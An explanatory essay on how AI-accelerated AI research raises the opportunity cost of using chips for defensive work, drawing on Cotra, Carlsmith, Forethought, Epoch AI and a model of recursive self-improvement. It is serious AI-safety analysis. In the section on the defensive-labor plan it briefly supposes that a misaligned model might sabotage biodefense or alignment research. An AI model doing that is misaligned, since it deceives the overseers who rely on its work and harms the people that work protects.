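# The Opportunity Cost of AI Labor When AI Speeds Up AI Research

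## What AI labor is and why its price matters for defense

AI labor is cognitive work done by running AI models, such as writing software, reading research papers, or searching code for security flaws. This work requires specialized chips. A chip-hour, which is one hour on one chip, can be used for many purposes, but an hour spent on one can't be spent on another. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up, so the opportunity cost of AI labor is the value of the best thing the same chips could have produced instead.

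The opportunity cost of AI labor matters for AI safety because AI models already do part of the work of AI research and may come to speed it up a great deal. A chip that spends an hour looking for security holes in hospital software could instead have spent it helping to build a stronger model. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI think this forgone gain could grow large enough to price out defensive work (work that reduces those risks) in the months when it matters most. Others think the same progress will make AI labor so plentiful that defense will be cheap.

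### From chips to finished tasks

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model by having thousands of chips adjust billions of numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. The result is a large file of those numbers. To use the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of a group of chips and enters a request. The chips compute a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Other software can run commands in the reply, return the results to the model and repeat the cycle until the task is complete. The computing power used to run trained models is called inference compute.

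How much labor a chip-hour yields is then a matter of arithmetic. Take some invented round numbers: a chip turns out 1,000 tokens a second across all the requests it handles at once, and one attempt at a task takes 200,000 tokens. In an hour the chip makes 18 attempts, and if half of them succeed it completes nine tasks. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rent of an H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026 on a one-year contract. At that rent each finished task costs about 26 cents. More generally:

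cost of a task = value of a chip-hour ÷ tasks completed per chip-hour

Much of the disagreement about defense is over whether the price of computing power will rise faster than the amount of work AI can do with it. Competition for chips raises the price, while better models get more work out of the same computing power because they need fewer tokens or fail less often. The price of AI work at a given level of quality, called the fixed-capability price, can therefore fall while chips get more expensive, even if the best model on the market costs as much as ever.

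A developer can sell what a chip-hour produces, as OpenAI does through ChatGPT, or use the hour for defensive work or capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Capabilities research needs inference compute for the models that do research tasks and experiment compute for the trial training runs that test ideas. In a 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that a leading developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for research, 10 percent for developing the models it releases and 40 percent for inference. Figures for Anthropic from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, are consistent with that estimate, at about $4.1 billion for training and about $2.7 billion for inference in 2025.

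The research half consists largely of experiments. Dylan Patel says the first training stage of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had gigawatts available. The share was small partly because it is hard to make chips at many sites work on one training run. Another reason, according to Epoch AI, is that companies at the frontier face many plausible research directions and have to spend heavily to learn which ideas work.

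### What a chip-hour costs its owner

A carpenter who earns $60 an hour, and has more customers than she has time for, spends five hours on Saturday mending her own fence. The timber costs her $40, and she also gives up $300 of paid work, which is the opportunity cost of her time. Suppose she spends the first hour closing a gap the dog escapes through, and the fifth sanding posts that nobody sees. Her work on the fence may well be worth $60 an hour on average. But the marginal return, which is what one more hour adds, has probably dropped below $60 by the afternoon, and from then on she would do better to take paid work.

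AI chips also have an opportunity cost. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* points out that their owners will run them in any case, so the decision that matters is what to run them for. In one quarter, Microsoft missed Wall Street's forecast for the growth of Azure, its cloud business, despite strong demand, because it had kept chips for its own products. The opportunity cost was the sales Azure could have made with those chips.

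The opportunity cost of AI labor can far exceed the price of the computing power it uses. Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of computing power costs a developer about $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. If Anthropic moved that megawatt from customers to biodefense, it would lose up to $50 million in revenue. That figure is an average, though, and Anthropic may earn much less from its last megawatt, which serves the customers least willing to pay. Additional defensive work also becomes less valuable as more of it is done, since the first thousand chip-hours of a search for software flaws will probably find more serious ones than the last thousand.

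### The plan to put AI labor to defensive use

The price of AI labor matters for AI safety because one plan for safety depends on it. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described the plan at length in an interview with Rob Wiblin, a host at the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The interview was recorded on 20 October 2025.

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the critical period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten or twenty years might then take one or two years, or even six months. She expects that, by default, nearly all AI labor would go into making better AI. The plan is to redirect as much of it as possible to protecting people from the next generations of systems. She treats this as a matter of degree. A full pause would put none of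 the world's AI labor into further AI progress, and a society could choose any point between that and the default. She notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have some version of the idea in their published safety plans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made the case some months earlier, in March 2025, in *AI for AI safety*. He described two feedback loops. In the research feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, AI labor improves the means of making AI safe. He proposes to keep using the safety loop to outpace or restrain the research loop. His later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that if capabilities research runs on fast, abundant AI labor while safety work depends on slow, scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time, unless the safety work needed turns out to be small or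 developers hold back.

Alignment research comes first on Cotra's list of uses for AI labor because the rest depends on it. People need AI systems that are honest and steerable, and each generation would help align its successor. In cyber defense, models that are good at finding vulnerabilities would help patch power grids and weapons systems before attackers find the same holes. For biodefense, she mentions detecting new pathogens faster, developing medical countermeasures faster, and producing protective equipment. Her last group is collective decision-making, where AI might help people find the truth together and reach compromises that most of them like.

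*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, adds specific tools to the list, including forecasting systems, automated negotiation, AI inspectors that could verify compliance with a treaty without leaking secrets, screening to stop people from synthesizing pandemic viruses, and better security against the theft of powerful models. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the list to AI-enabled autocracy, races for resources in space, and the moral standing of digital beings.

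These uses differ in how much they depend on chips. Protective equipment needs factories, and a treaty needs officials from both countries to meet in person, as Cotra points out. Alignment research and the search for software flaws are mostly computation and take much the same skills as AI research, so models will probably be good at them early. The price of AI labor matters most for these two uses.

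The plan also depends on conditions that may not hold. Cotra says that the critical period must last at least six months or a year; if AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days, nobody would have time to redirect AI labor. The models must be good at more than AI research. Their users must also be able to rely on their work, since a misaligned model would have reason to sabotage biodefense as much as alignment research. The failure she considers most likely is that companies under pressure from competitors may not redirect much of their AI labor. A developer with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might have only 100 of them working on safety.

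### Why defense might be priced out

Competitive pressure has a price attached, and one can set out the argument about that price in four steps:

1. AI labor speeds up AI research. A developer that puts more AI labor, or better AI labor, on research problems finds improvements sooner.
2. The gains compound. Each improvement yields a more able or cheaper model, which brings the next improvement closer, so a chip-hour of research pays off again in later rounds.
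3. Chips are limited in the short run, and their owners can move them between uses.
4. Each defensive use must therefore outbid a high return, namely what the same chip-hour would have earned in capabilities research.

The size of the return depends on how much each round of research contributes to the next, and working that out takes a formal model. There is direct evidence for the scarcity in premise 3. Renting an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. Supply responds slowly. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* splits the roughly threefold yearly growth in computing power into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from production capacity that AI takes over from other devices. The last factor starts to run out by the end of 2027.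 More spending cannot quickly raise the other two, because orders have to pass down a long chain of suppliers, as far as the companies that make mirrors for chip-printing machines.

However, a developer that badly wants more chips can outbid other users for them, even when chips are scarce worldwide. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for such a developer and stronger for a hospital or a charity, which has to bid against the developer for the same chips.

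Developers also shift computing power between uses. Reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that by 2025 the split between research and inference was roughly even. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled that year, so the company could change the proportions by choosing where new chips went.

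The step from premise 3 to the conclusion relies on an unstated assumption about who pays for defense. A secure power grid protects millions of people who pay the developer nothing, and Cotra observes that society today doesn't spend a large share of its income on biodefense or cyber defense. Defense projects have to pay the developer more than it would earn by using the same AI labor to advance capabilities, so they could lose out even if defense were worth far more to the world than another increment of capability.

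Cotra states the argument briefly and as a possibility. She sees two obstacles to a philanthropic funder buying AI labor during the critical period. A company with a long lead might keep its best models to itself. Or it might sell access, but "the price just might be way too steep", because it could use the same compute to train more powerful AIs and might value that very highly. She thinks the price problem is the easier of the two, since funders can hedge by owning chips or shares that rise along with the price of compute. Her remark concerns outside buyers, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own alignment team. Even if the team isn't charged for compute, the chip-hours it uses are unavailable to the developer's capabilities researchers.

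Parts of this reasoning predate the interview. Seven months earlier, Forethought wrote that as AI automates research, the allocation of compute will increasingly determine how fast each application progresses, and urged people to persuade those who decide that allocation. It did not explain what those decision-makers would be giving up.

Dylan Patel's version, from a 2026 interview, is the closest to Cotra's, though he is talking about ordinary customers. He expects developers to devote a shrinking share of their chips to inference even as each megawatt of it earns more, because research should earn them more later. If they turn away customers who pay $60 million or $70 million a megawatt, a defender who can pay less is unlikely to get any. Patel calls his view "very non-consensus" and concedes that the companies do not calculate these future earnings. His evidence is also indirect. Anthropic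 kept adding chips in the months before the interview while its revenue growth slowed, and he infers that the new chips went to research.

Chips could also become too expensive for defenders even without a research feedback loop. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that if one H100 could run a software engineer of human ability, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times the current rate, and low-value uses would drop out of the market. Defenders would then be bidding against commercial customers, but a general rise in chip prices would make capabilities research more expensive too. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which models developers that spend on both safety and performance, finds that for identical developers, cheaper compute increases safety only if safety has the higher returns to scale. If safety takes a growing share of compute as systems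 become more capable, more expensive compute is likely to help. Cotra's narrower worry, that one use of chips becomes more valuable relative to the others, is harder to escape.

### Abundance and the other objections

On the abundance view, chip-hours may become very valuable, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tasks each chip-hour completes. If a chip-hour becomes ten times as valuable but completes a hundred times as many tasks of a given kind, each task costs a tenth of what it did. Forethought therefore advises people who work on catastrophic risks to "plan for a world with abundant cognition", and to consider leaving some jobs until AI can do them cheaply. But formal models of abundance do not make the work free. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the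 opportunity cost of the computing power that the work requires. On the abundance view, the error is in step 4, which infers that defense will be expensive because chip-hours are, without accounting for how much defense each chip-hour provides.

Other objections target earlier steps in the argument. Against premise 1, that AI labor speeds up AI research, critics reply that ideas are worth little until they are tested, and tests need experiment compute. The strength of this objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI labor and experiment compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Diminishing returns threaten premise 2, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gains may fade before they compound very far. Premise 3 is more secure over six months than over six years, because manufacturers eventually build more factories.

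Step 4 also assumes that developers can and will use each chip-hour wherever it earns the most. But a company might reserve chips for safety because its own rules or the law require it, or because it cannot sell a model that nobody trusts. Close competitors might force one another to keep selling AI labor to outsiders. And if governments or the companies themselves agreed to slow capabilities research, that research would no longer outbid other uses of chips.

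## How faster AI research raises the value of a chip-hour

The argument that defense will be priced out depends on how much a chip-hour can earn in capabilities research. A simple model of how a developer divides its chips shows what determines that amount and what would raise it.

### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power for the next few months and can't get more in that time. This is fairly realistic, because AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and a developer that orders too little has to live with the shortage for a while. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and has signaled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than overbuy. The fixed supply matters because if the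 developer could rent another chip-hour at once for $2.35, the opportunity cost of its own chip-hours couldn't rise much above that.

The developer can put each unit into sales, research or defense, and each use has diminishing returns. Suppose the last unit in research is worth more to the developer than the last unit in defense. It then gains by moving a unit from defense to research, which lowers the marginal return in research and raises it in defense. It has no reason to stop until:

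value of the last unit in sales = value of the last unit in research = value of the last unit in defense

That common value is the opportunity cost of defense. As an invented example, suppose the value of one more unit in any use is a weight divided by the number of units already there, and the weights are 40 for sales, 50 for research and 10 for defense. A developer with 100 units then allocates 40 to sales, 50 to research and 10 to defense, and the last unit is worth 1 in each use. The table shows what happens when the weights change.

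| Case | Sales | Research | Defense | Value of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Research becomes four times as valuable | 16 | 80 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Research and defense both become four times as valuable | 14.3 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 2.8 |

When only research becomes more valuable, defense loses more than half its chips, even though the developer values defense as much as before. The opportunity cost rises 2.5-fold rather than fourfold because the developer moves chips into research, which lowers the marginal return there. If stronger AI also makes defense more urgent, as seems likely, defense can end up with more chips than it started with, even though the opportunity cost of each chip has risen 2.8-fold. A high opportunity cost therefore doesn't by itself mean a developer will do less defensive work.

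A higher average return on research doesn't always raise the opportunity cost of defense. Suppose better AI quadruples the value of the first 30 units of research and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole becomes far more valuable, but the fiftieth unit is still worth 1, so the developer has no reason to move any chips and the opportunity cost of defense doesn't change.

Sales can also raise the opportunity cost, since a chip that did a software engineer's job would earn many times its current rent. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that such sales will matter more than research, because a company that does research captures little of the value it creates. That argument covers research in the whole economy, though, and a developer probably keeps more of the gain from research on its own models, at least until competitors work out the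 same improvements. Whether sales or research is worth more makes little difference for defense, since defensive work has to match the value of both to get chips.

How developers split their chips today is weak evidence of what the last chip-hour is worth. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a developer should spend comparable amounts on training and inference if it can trade one for the other while keeping performance the same, so a roughly even split could arise without any research feedback loop. The split also varies widely between companies. Anthropic spent about 1.5 times as much on research compute as on inference, while the ratios at two much smaller companies in Epoch AI's comparison were about 4 and 20. A company with few customers soon runs out of valuable sales, so it may put nearly all its chips into research even if the last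 chip-hour there adds little value.

### Research now, defense later

Most of the value of a chip-hour spent on research comes from making later chip-hours more productive. If the research leads to a model that does 1 percent more work per chip-hour, the developer gets that gain on every chip that runs the model, so research is worth more when more chips will use the results.

A two-period example makes this concrete. A developer has 100 units of compute now and 100 later, and cares only about the total amount of defensive work. It spends R units on research now and the remaining 100 − R on defense. Research raises the efficiency of later work from 1 to 1 + 2 × √(R/100), and the developer spends all of its later compute on defense. So:

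total defensive work = (100 − R) + 100 × (1 + 2 × √(R/100))

| Research now (R) | Defense now | Later efficiency | Defense later | Total defense | Later defense added by one more unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 200 | very large |
| 25 | 75 | 2.0 | 200 | 275 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 36 | 2.6 | 260 | 296 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |

At R = 25, one more unit of research means one less unit of defense now and two more later, so the opportunity cost of a unit of defense now is two units later. The marginal return falls as research grows, but it stays above 1 until R = 100. The best plan is therefore to do no defensive work in the first period, which yields 300 units in total, compared with 200 with no research. Even someone who cares only about defense may want to do research first, if there is time to use the results and the research adds no danger.

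But the last part of the switch to research achieves little. Raising R from 64 to 100 gives up 36 units of present defense for a net gain of 4. A developer with urgent flaws to patch could keep a third of its chips on defense and lose little more than 1 percent of the total.

The best plan also depends heavily on how productive research is. If research had half the effect, so that later efficiency were 1 + √(R/100), the developer would do best to stop at R = 25, for a total of 225. With the original research effect, if the developer expected 300 units of compute later instead of 100, the last unit of research at R = 100 would still add three units of defense. That is realistic when the world's AI computing power grows roughly threefold a year. Expecting many more chips soon therefore raises a developer's opportunity cost of using its chips for defense now.

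The opportunity cost of early defense is high in this example, even without a feedback loop, because one round of improvement applies to a large amount of later work. The developer does research once, and the resulting better AI never does any research itself.

### How the feedback loop works

In reality, better AI also helps with the next round of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would make progress speed up without outside help. The paper is about the pace of AI progress rather than the price of defense, but the quantities that determine that pace also determine how much a chip-hour of research is worth.

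They describe AI progress with these variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | The inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability |
| AI capabilities | How able the models are, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale |
| Training compute | The computing power that goes into training the models |
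| Human labor | The work of human researchers |
| Experiment compute and inference compute | The computing power for trial runs and for AI labor in research |
| Data | What the models learn from |
| Economic output | Either the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company |

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to track how much less training it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

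Elasticities link the variables. Each one is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same, which is different from the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues start with economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which the pace of new improvements depends on the number of researchers and on how far the technology has already advanced. Past progress can speed up new improvements, because researchers build on it, or slow them, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Self-feedback is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to past progress. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more researchers.

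The authors then add what they call the core feedback loop. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI finds improvements faster, and those improvements raise efficiency again. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Adding the self-feedback gives the total elasticity, and the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration is:

self-feedback + (response of improvements to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

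Suppose human labor and compute are constant, the self-feedback is 0.5, and a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable. If each extra percent of capability speeds up improvements by 0.15 percent, the total elasticity is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.8, so efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls. If each extra percent of capability speeds up improvements by 0.35 percent instead, the total is 1.2, and the growth rate rises as efficiency does. If the total is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially.

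Self-sustaining acceleration is weaker than an "intelligence explosion", which the paper defines as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It also differs from full automation. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' model they might not, because good ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. An acceleration can also end if the elasticities fall as another input, such as experiment compute, becomes the bottleneck.

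An acceleration might also be narrow, with AI getting much better at tasks that give quick, clear feedback, such as making algorithms run faster, but not at most other economic work. Those narrow skills are enough for AI to keep speeding up AI research. The two-period example, however, assumes that research makes defensive work more efficient. If the gains reach little besides capabilities research, the developer's opportunity cost of defense rises without the expected benefit to later defensive work. The search for software flaws would probably benefit more than work on treaties.

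Or AI might speed up only one part of the training process. If two parts each use half of the training compute, and AI reduces one part's use to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half and no further until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind.

They also model economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more money and the money buys more chips and data. These loops make a chip-hour sold to customers worth more than the revenue it brings in, because some of that revenue pays for later research. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the evidence is stronger for the loop through chips than for the loop through algorithms, and developers' revenue has grown by about 4 to 5 times a year while their computing power has grown by 3 to 4 times. But new chips take time to make,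 so Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their estimates.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To connect the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human labor, AI labor and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. They can then write the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

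The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper takes both to be roughly threefold a year, so the return is 1. It uses 6.5 for the response of capabilities to efficiency, based on the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

They have almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capabilities, so they work out how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

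Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study by METR found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

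Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They add that the loops appear to be getting stronger and that their model doesn't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

The 9 percent figure is probably too high. The engineers were estimating their own productivity, and the authors consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Engineering is also only part of research, so an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't produce four times the research effort.

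However, 9 percent is the average gain per point over more than a year of progress, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and also came from the last eight, each added 9 percent. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these cases.

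The conclusion also depends on the return to research. One estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, below their estimate of 9. But research effort may also have more than tripled each year, which would raise the threshold again.

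One reason to suspect faster growth is that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, according to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's announcement of a model family. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, so it may still be modest. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress, but they do suggest that it found many more uses for AI labor in research, which displaced other uses of the same compute.

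AI labor's share of spending gives another way to estimate the missing factor, using the same reasoning as the allocation model. A developer that wants the most research for its money spends on researchers, experiments and AI labor until the last dollar on each adds the same amount. In that case, a 1 percent increase in an input that takes 20 percent of the budget raises research effort by 0.2 percent. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older Epoch AI estimates that one point on the index is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI labor. AI labor would then have to take up between half and all of research spending for one more point to raise research effort by 15 percent.

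No company publishes that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. This supports their verdict without relying on engineers' self-reports. One weakness is that the figures on the value of capability come from two separate studies of different tasks and older models.

The estimate of 6.5 also assumes that better algorithms help as much as more training compute, whatever the size of the training run. Other researchers have found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If many improvements help only in runs that are too large for developers' current chips, developers won't benefit from those improvements until they get more chips. That would lower the value of research during a critical period of six months or a year, when a developer's stock of chips can't grow much.

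### The loop through cheaper inference

A developer can also make trained models run more efficiently. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate training efficiency, which determines how capable a model is after a given training run, from inference efficiency, which determines how much AI labor a given amount of inference compute provides. If inference efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research work.

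This adds two feedback loops. Cheaper inference yields more AI labor, which can make inference cheaper still. There is also a loop that crosses between the two kinds of research: more capable models find ways to make inference cheaper, and the additional AI labor helps find better ways to train models. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

core loop + inference loop > 1

The two terms can be written with six quantities:

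- s: the self-feedback in research on training
- p: the response of capabilities to training efficiency
- q: the response of training improvements to capabilities
- i: the response of inference improvements to capabilities
- m: the response of training improvements to the amount of AI labor
- n: the total feedback within research on inference

The core loop is then (q × p) ÷ (1 − s), and the inference loop is (m × i × p) ÷ ((1 − s) × (1 − n)). The divisors account for feedback within each kind of research, so a gain counts for more if it makes further gains easier.

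In the earlier example, with s = 0.5, p = 2 and q = 0.15, the core loop is 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent implies about the same value. If i is 0.2, n is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the inference loop adds 0.16, and the sum of 0.76 is below the 1 needed to sustain an acceleration. If m is 0.3 instead, the inference loop adds 0.48 and the sum is 1.08, so the two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

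The outcome depends on how much research gains from more AI labor of the same quality. The best evidence comes from a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents' first improvements cost less than that. But as spending rose, their progress slowed much faster than the humans' and roughly leveled off at a few thousand dollars per run.

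Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the inference loop is weak at present. The evidence is thin, since the agents' results come from one run on one problem that skilled people had already worked on. A developer also has many research problems and can move its agents to another when they get stuck. Still, the experiment shows how a high average return can go with a low marginal one. The agents got good value from the first few hundred dollars and almost nothing from the last few hundred. If that pattern held across most of AI research, a developer would give up little by moving its last chip-hours of AI labor to defense, even if AI had greatly sped up its research overall.

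### Whether the loop has to sustain itself

The opportunity cost of defense can become high without self-sustaining acceleration if research yields a large return within the time that the developer cares about. The two-period example has such a return with no feedback loop, and even a loop too weak to sustain acceleration increases the return.

The value of extra research depends partly on how long the gain lasts. Suppose a developer raises its research effort by 1 percent for one week. At the end of the week, its algorithmic efficiency is slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the total elasticity is below 1, this lead shrinks over time, since the developer would have found much of the same improvement later anyway, but it is still useful while it lasts. If the total elasticity is exactly 1, the lead stays the same in percentage terms, and if it is above 1, the lead grows.

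One can add up the lead over the following year to measure what the extra week of effort was worth. If the pace of progress stays constant during the year, the growth equation in Cunningham and colleagues' model makes this sum proportional to

(1 − e^(−(1 − ε) × G)) ÷ (1 − ε)

where ε is the total elasticity and G is the natural logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows over the year. When ε is exactly 1, the sum is proportional to G itself. For an ordinary year, in which efficiency triples, G is about 1.1. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that automated AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. These cases put G at about 3.3 and 11.

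The table gives the value of the extra research effort in each case, scaled so that the value in an ordinary year with a total elasticity of 0.6 is 1.

| Total elasticity | Ordinary year | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 45 |

The value of extra research effort changes smoothly as the total elasticity passes 1. In an ordinary year, crossing that threshold hardly matters, because a lead has little time to shrink or grow. The pace of progress matters more. A core loop of 0.6, with a self-feedback between 0 and 0.5, implies a total elasticity between 0.6 and 0.8. At those values, a year with ten years' worth of progress would make extra research effort about three to five times as valuable as in an ordinary year. So even if Cunningham and colleagues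 are right that the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, developers could still face a much higher opportunity cost if something else, such as a large increase in chips, sped up progress.

Self-sustaining acceleration makes a large difference once progress is very fast. In the column for ten years of progress in one, the value of research rises from 5 at an elasticity of 0.8 to 45 at 1.2. Competition could raise it further. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra notes that when companies all grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays fixed. But when growth speeds up, the company that reaches each stage first pulls further ahead. The leading developer would then have reason to value a chip-hour of research for protecting its lead as well as for improving its models, and a week's delay would hurt it more than it does today.

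## How bottlenecks and diminishing returns limit that value

A thousand AI agents may achieve hardly more than a hundred would if they share the chips for a hundred experiments, or if they all find the same easy improvement. Whether a developer could then move the other nine hundred to defense with little loss depends on what the agents are short of, because the chips that run them can often be used for something else.

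### Why more AI researchers may add little

Experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Extra researchers who bring no extra chips have to share the existing ones. They can save some compute by designing tests more carefully and dropping weak ideas sooner, but they still need compute to run the remaining tests.

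Some steps must also happen in sequence. Suppose a project takes four days of reading, coding and analysis and six days of waiting for trial runs, each of which depends on the result of the one before. AI that does the four days of work 100 times as fast shortens the project from ten days to just over six, a speedup of about 1.7 times. A hundred more agents could start other projects in the meantime, but they couldn't finish this one sooner.

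Good ideas also get harder to find, and AI agents may run out of them sooner than people do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asks why, if an agent improves a program more than a person could for $1,000, running the agent twice wouldn't double the gain. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent quickly and cheaply picks the apples within its reach, so a second run finds almost nothing, while people keep picking at their usual rate. In this analogy, an agent's advantage over people depends on how much work agents, not people, have already done on the problem. A stronger model would reach apples that no agent had picked, so the return on AI labor might jump with each new model and then fall until the next. If so, a developer would give up the least by lending AI labor to defense toward the end of each cycle.

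The evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers working on it has grown, which implies that AI researchers could more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. But experiment compute also grew enormously over the same period. If the additional experiments produced much of the progress, adding researchers with the same compute would achieve less than this comparison suggests.

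### A formula for labor and experiments

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is labor, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Research effort then determines how fast algorithms improve:

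pace of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of one another's work.

If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and adding labor can raise research effort without limit even if experiment compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort approaches a ceiling that only more experiments can raise. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. Better models then let each inference chip do 100 times as much research work, while experiment compute stays the same. The table compares the results with the starting point, where each figure is 1.

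| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort | Return on one more chip-hour of AI labor | Return on one more chip-hour of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 3.9 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI labor only doubles research effort, and an extra chip-hour of AI labor becomes nearly worthless. But an extra chip-hour of experiments becomes almost four times as valuable, because so many agents have ideas they need to test. In all three cases, at least one research use of a chip becomes more valuable.

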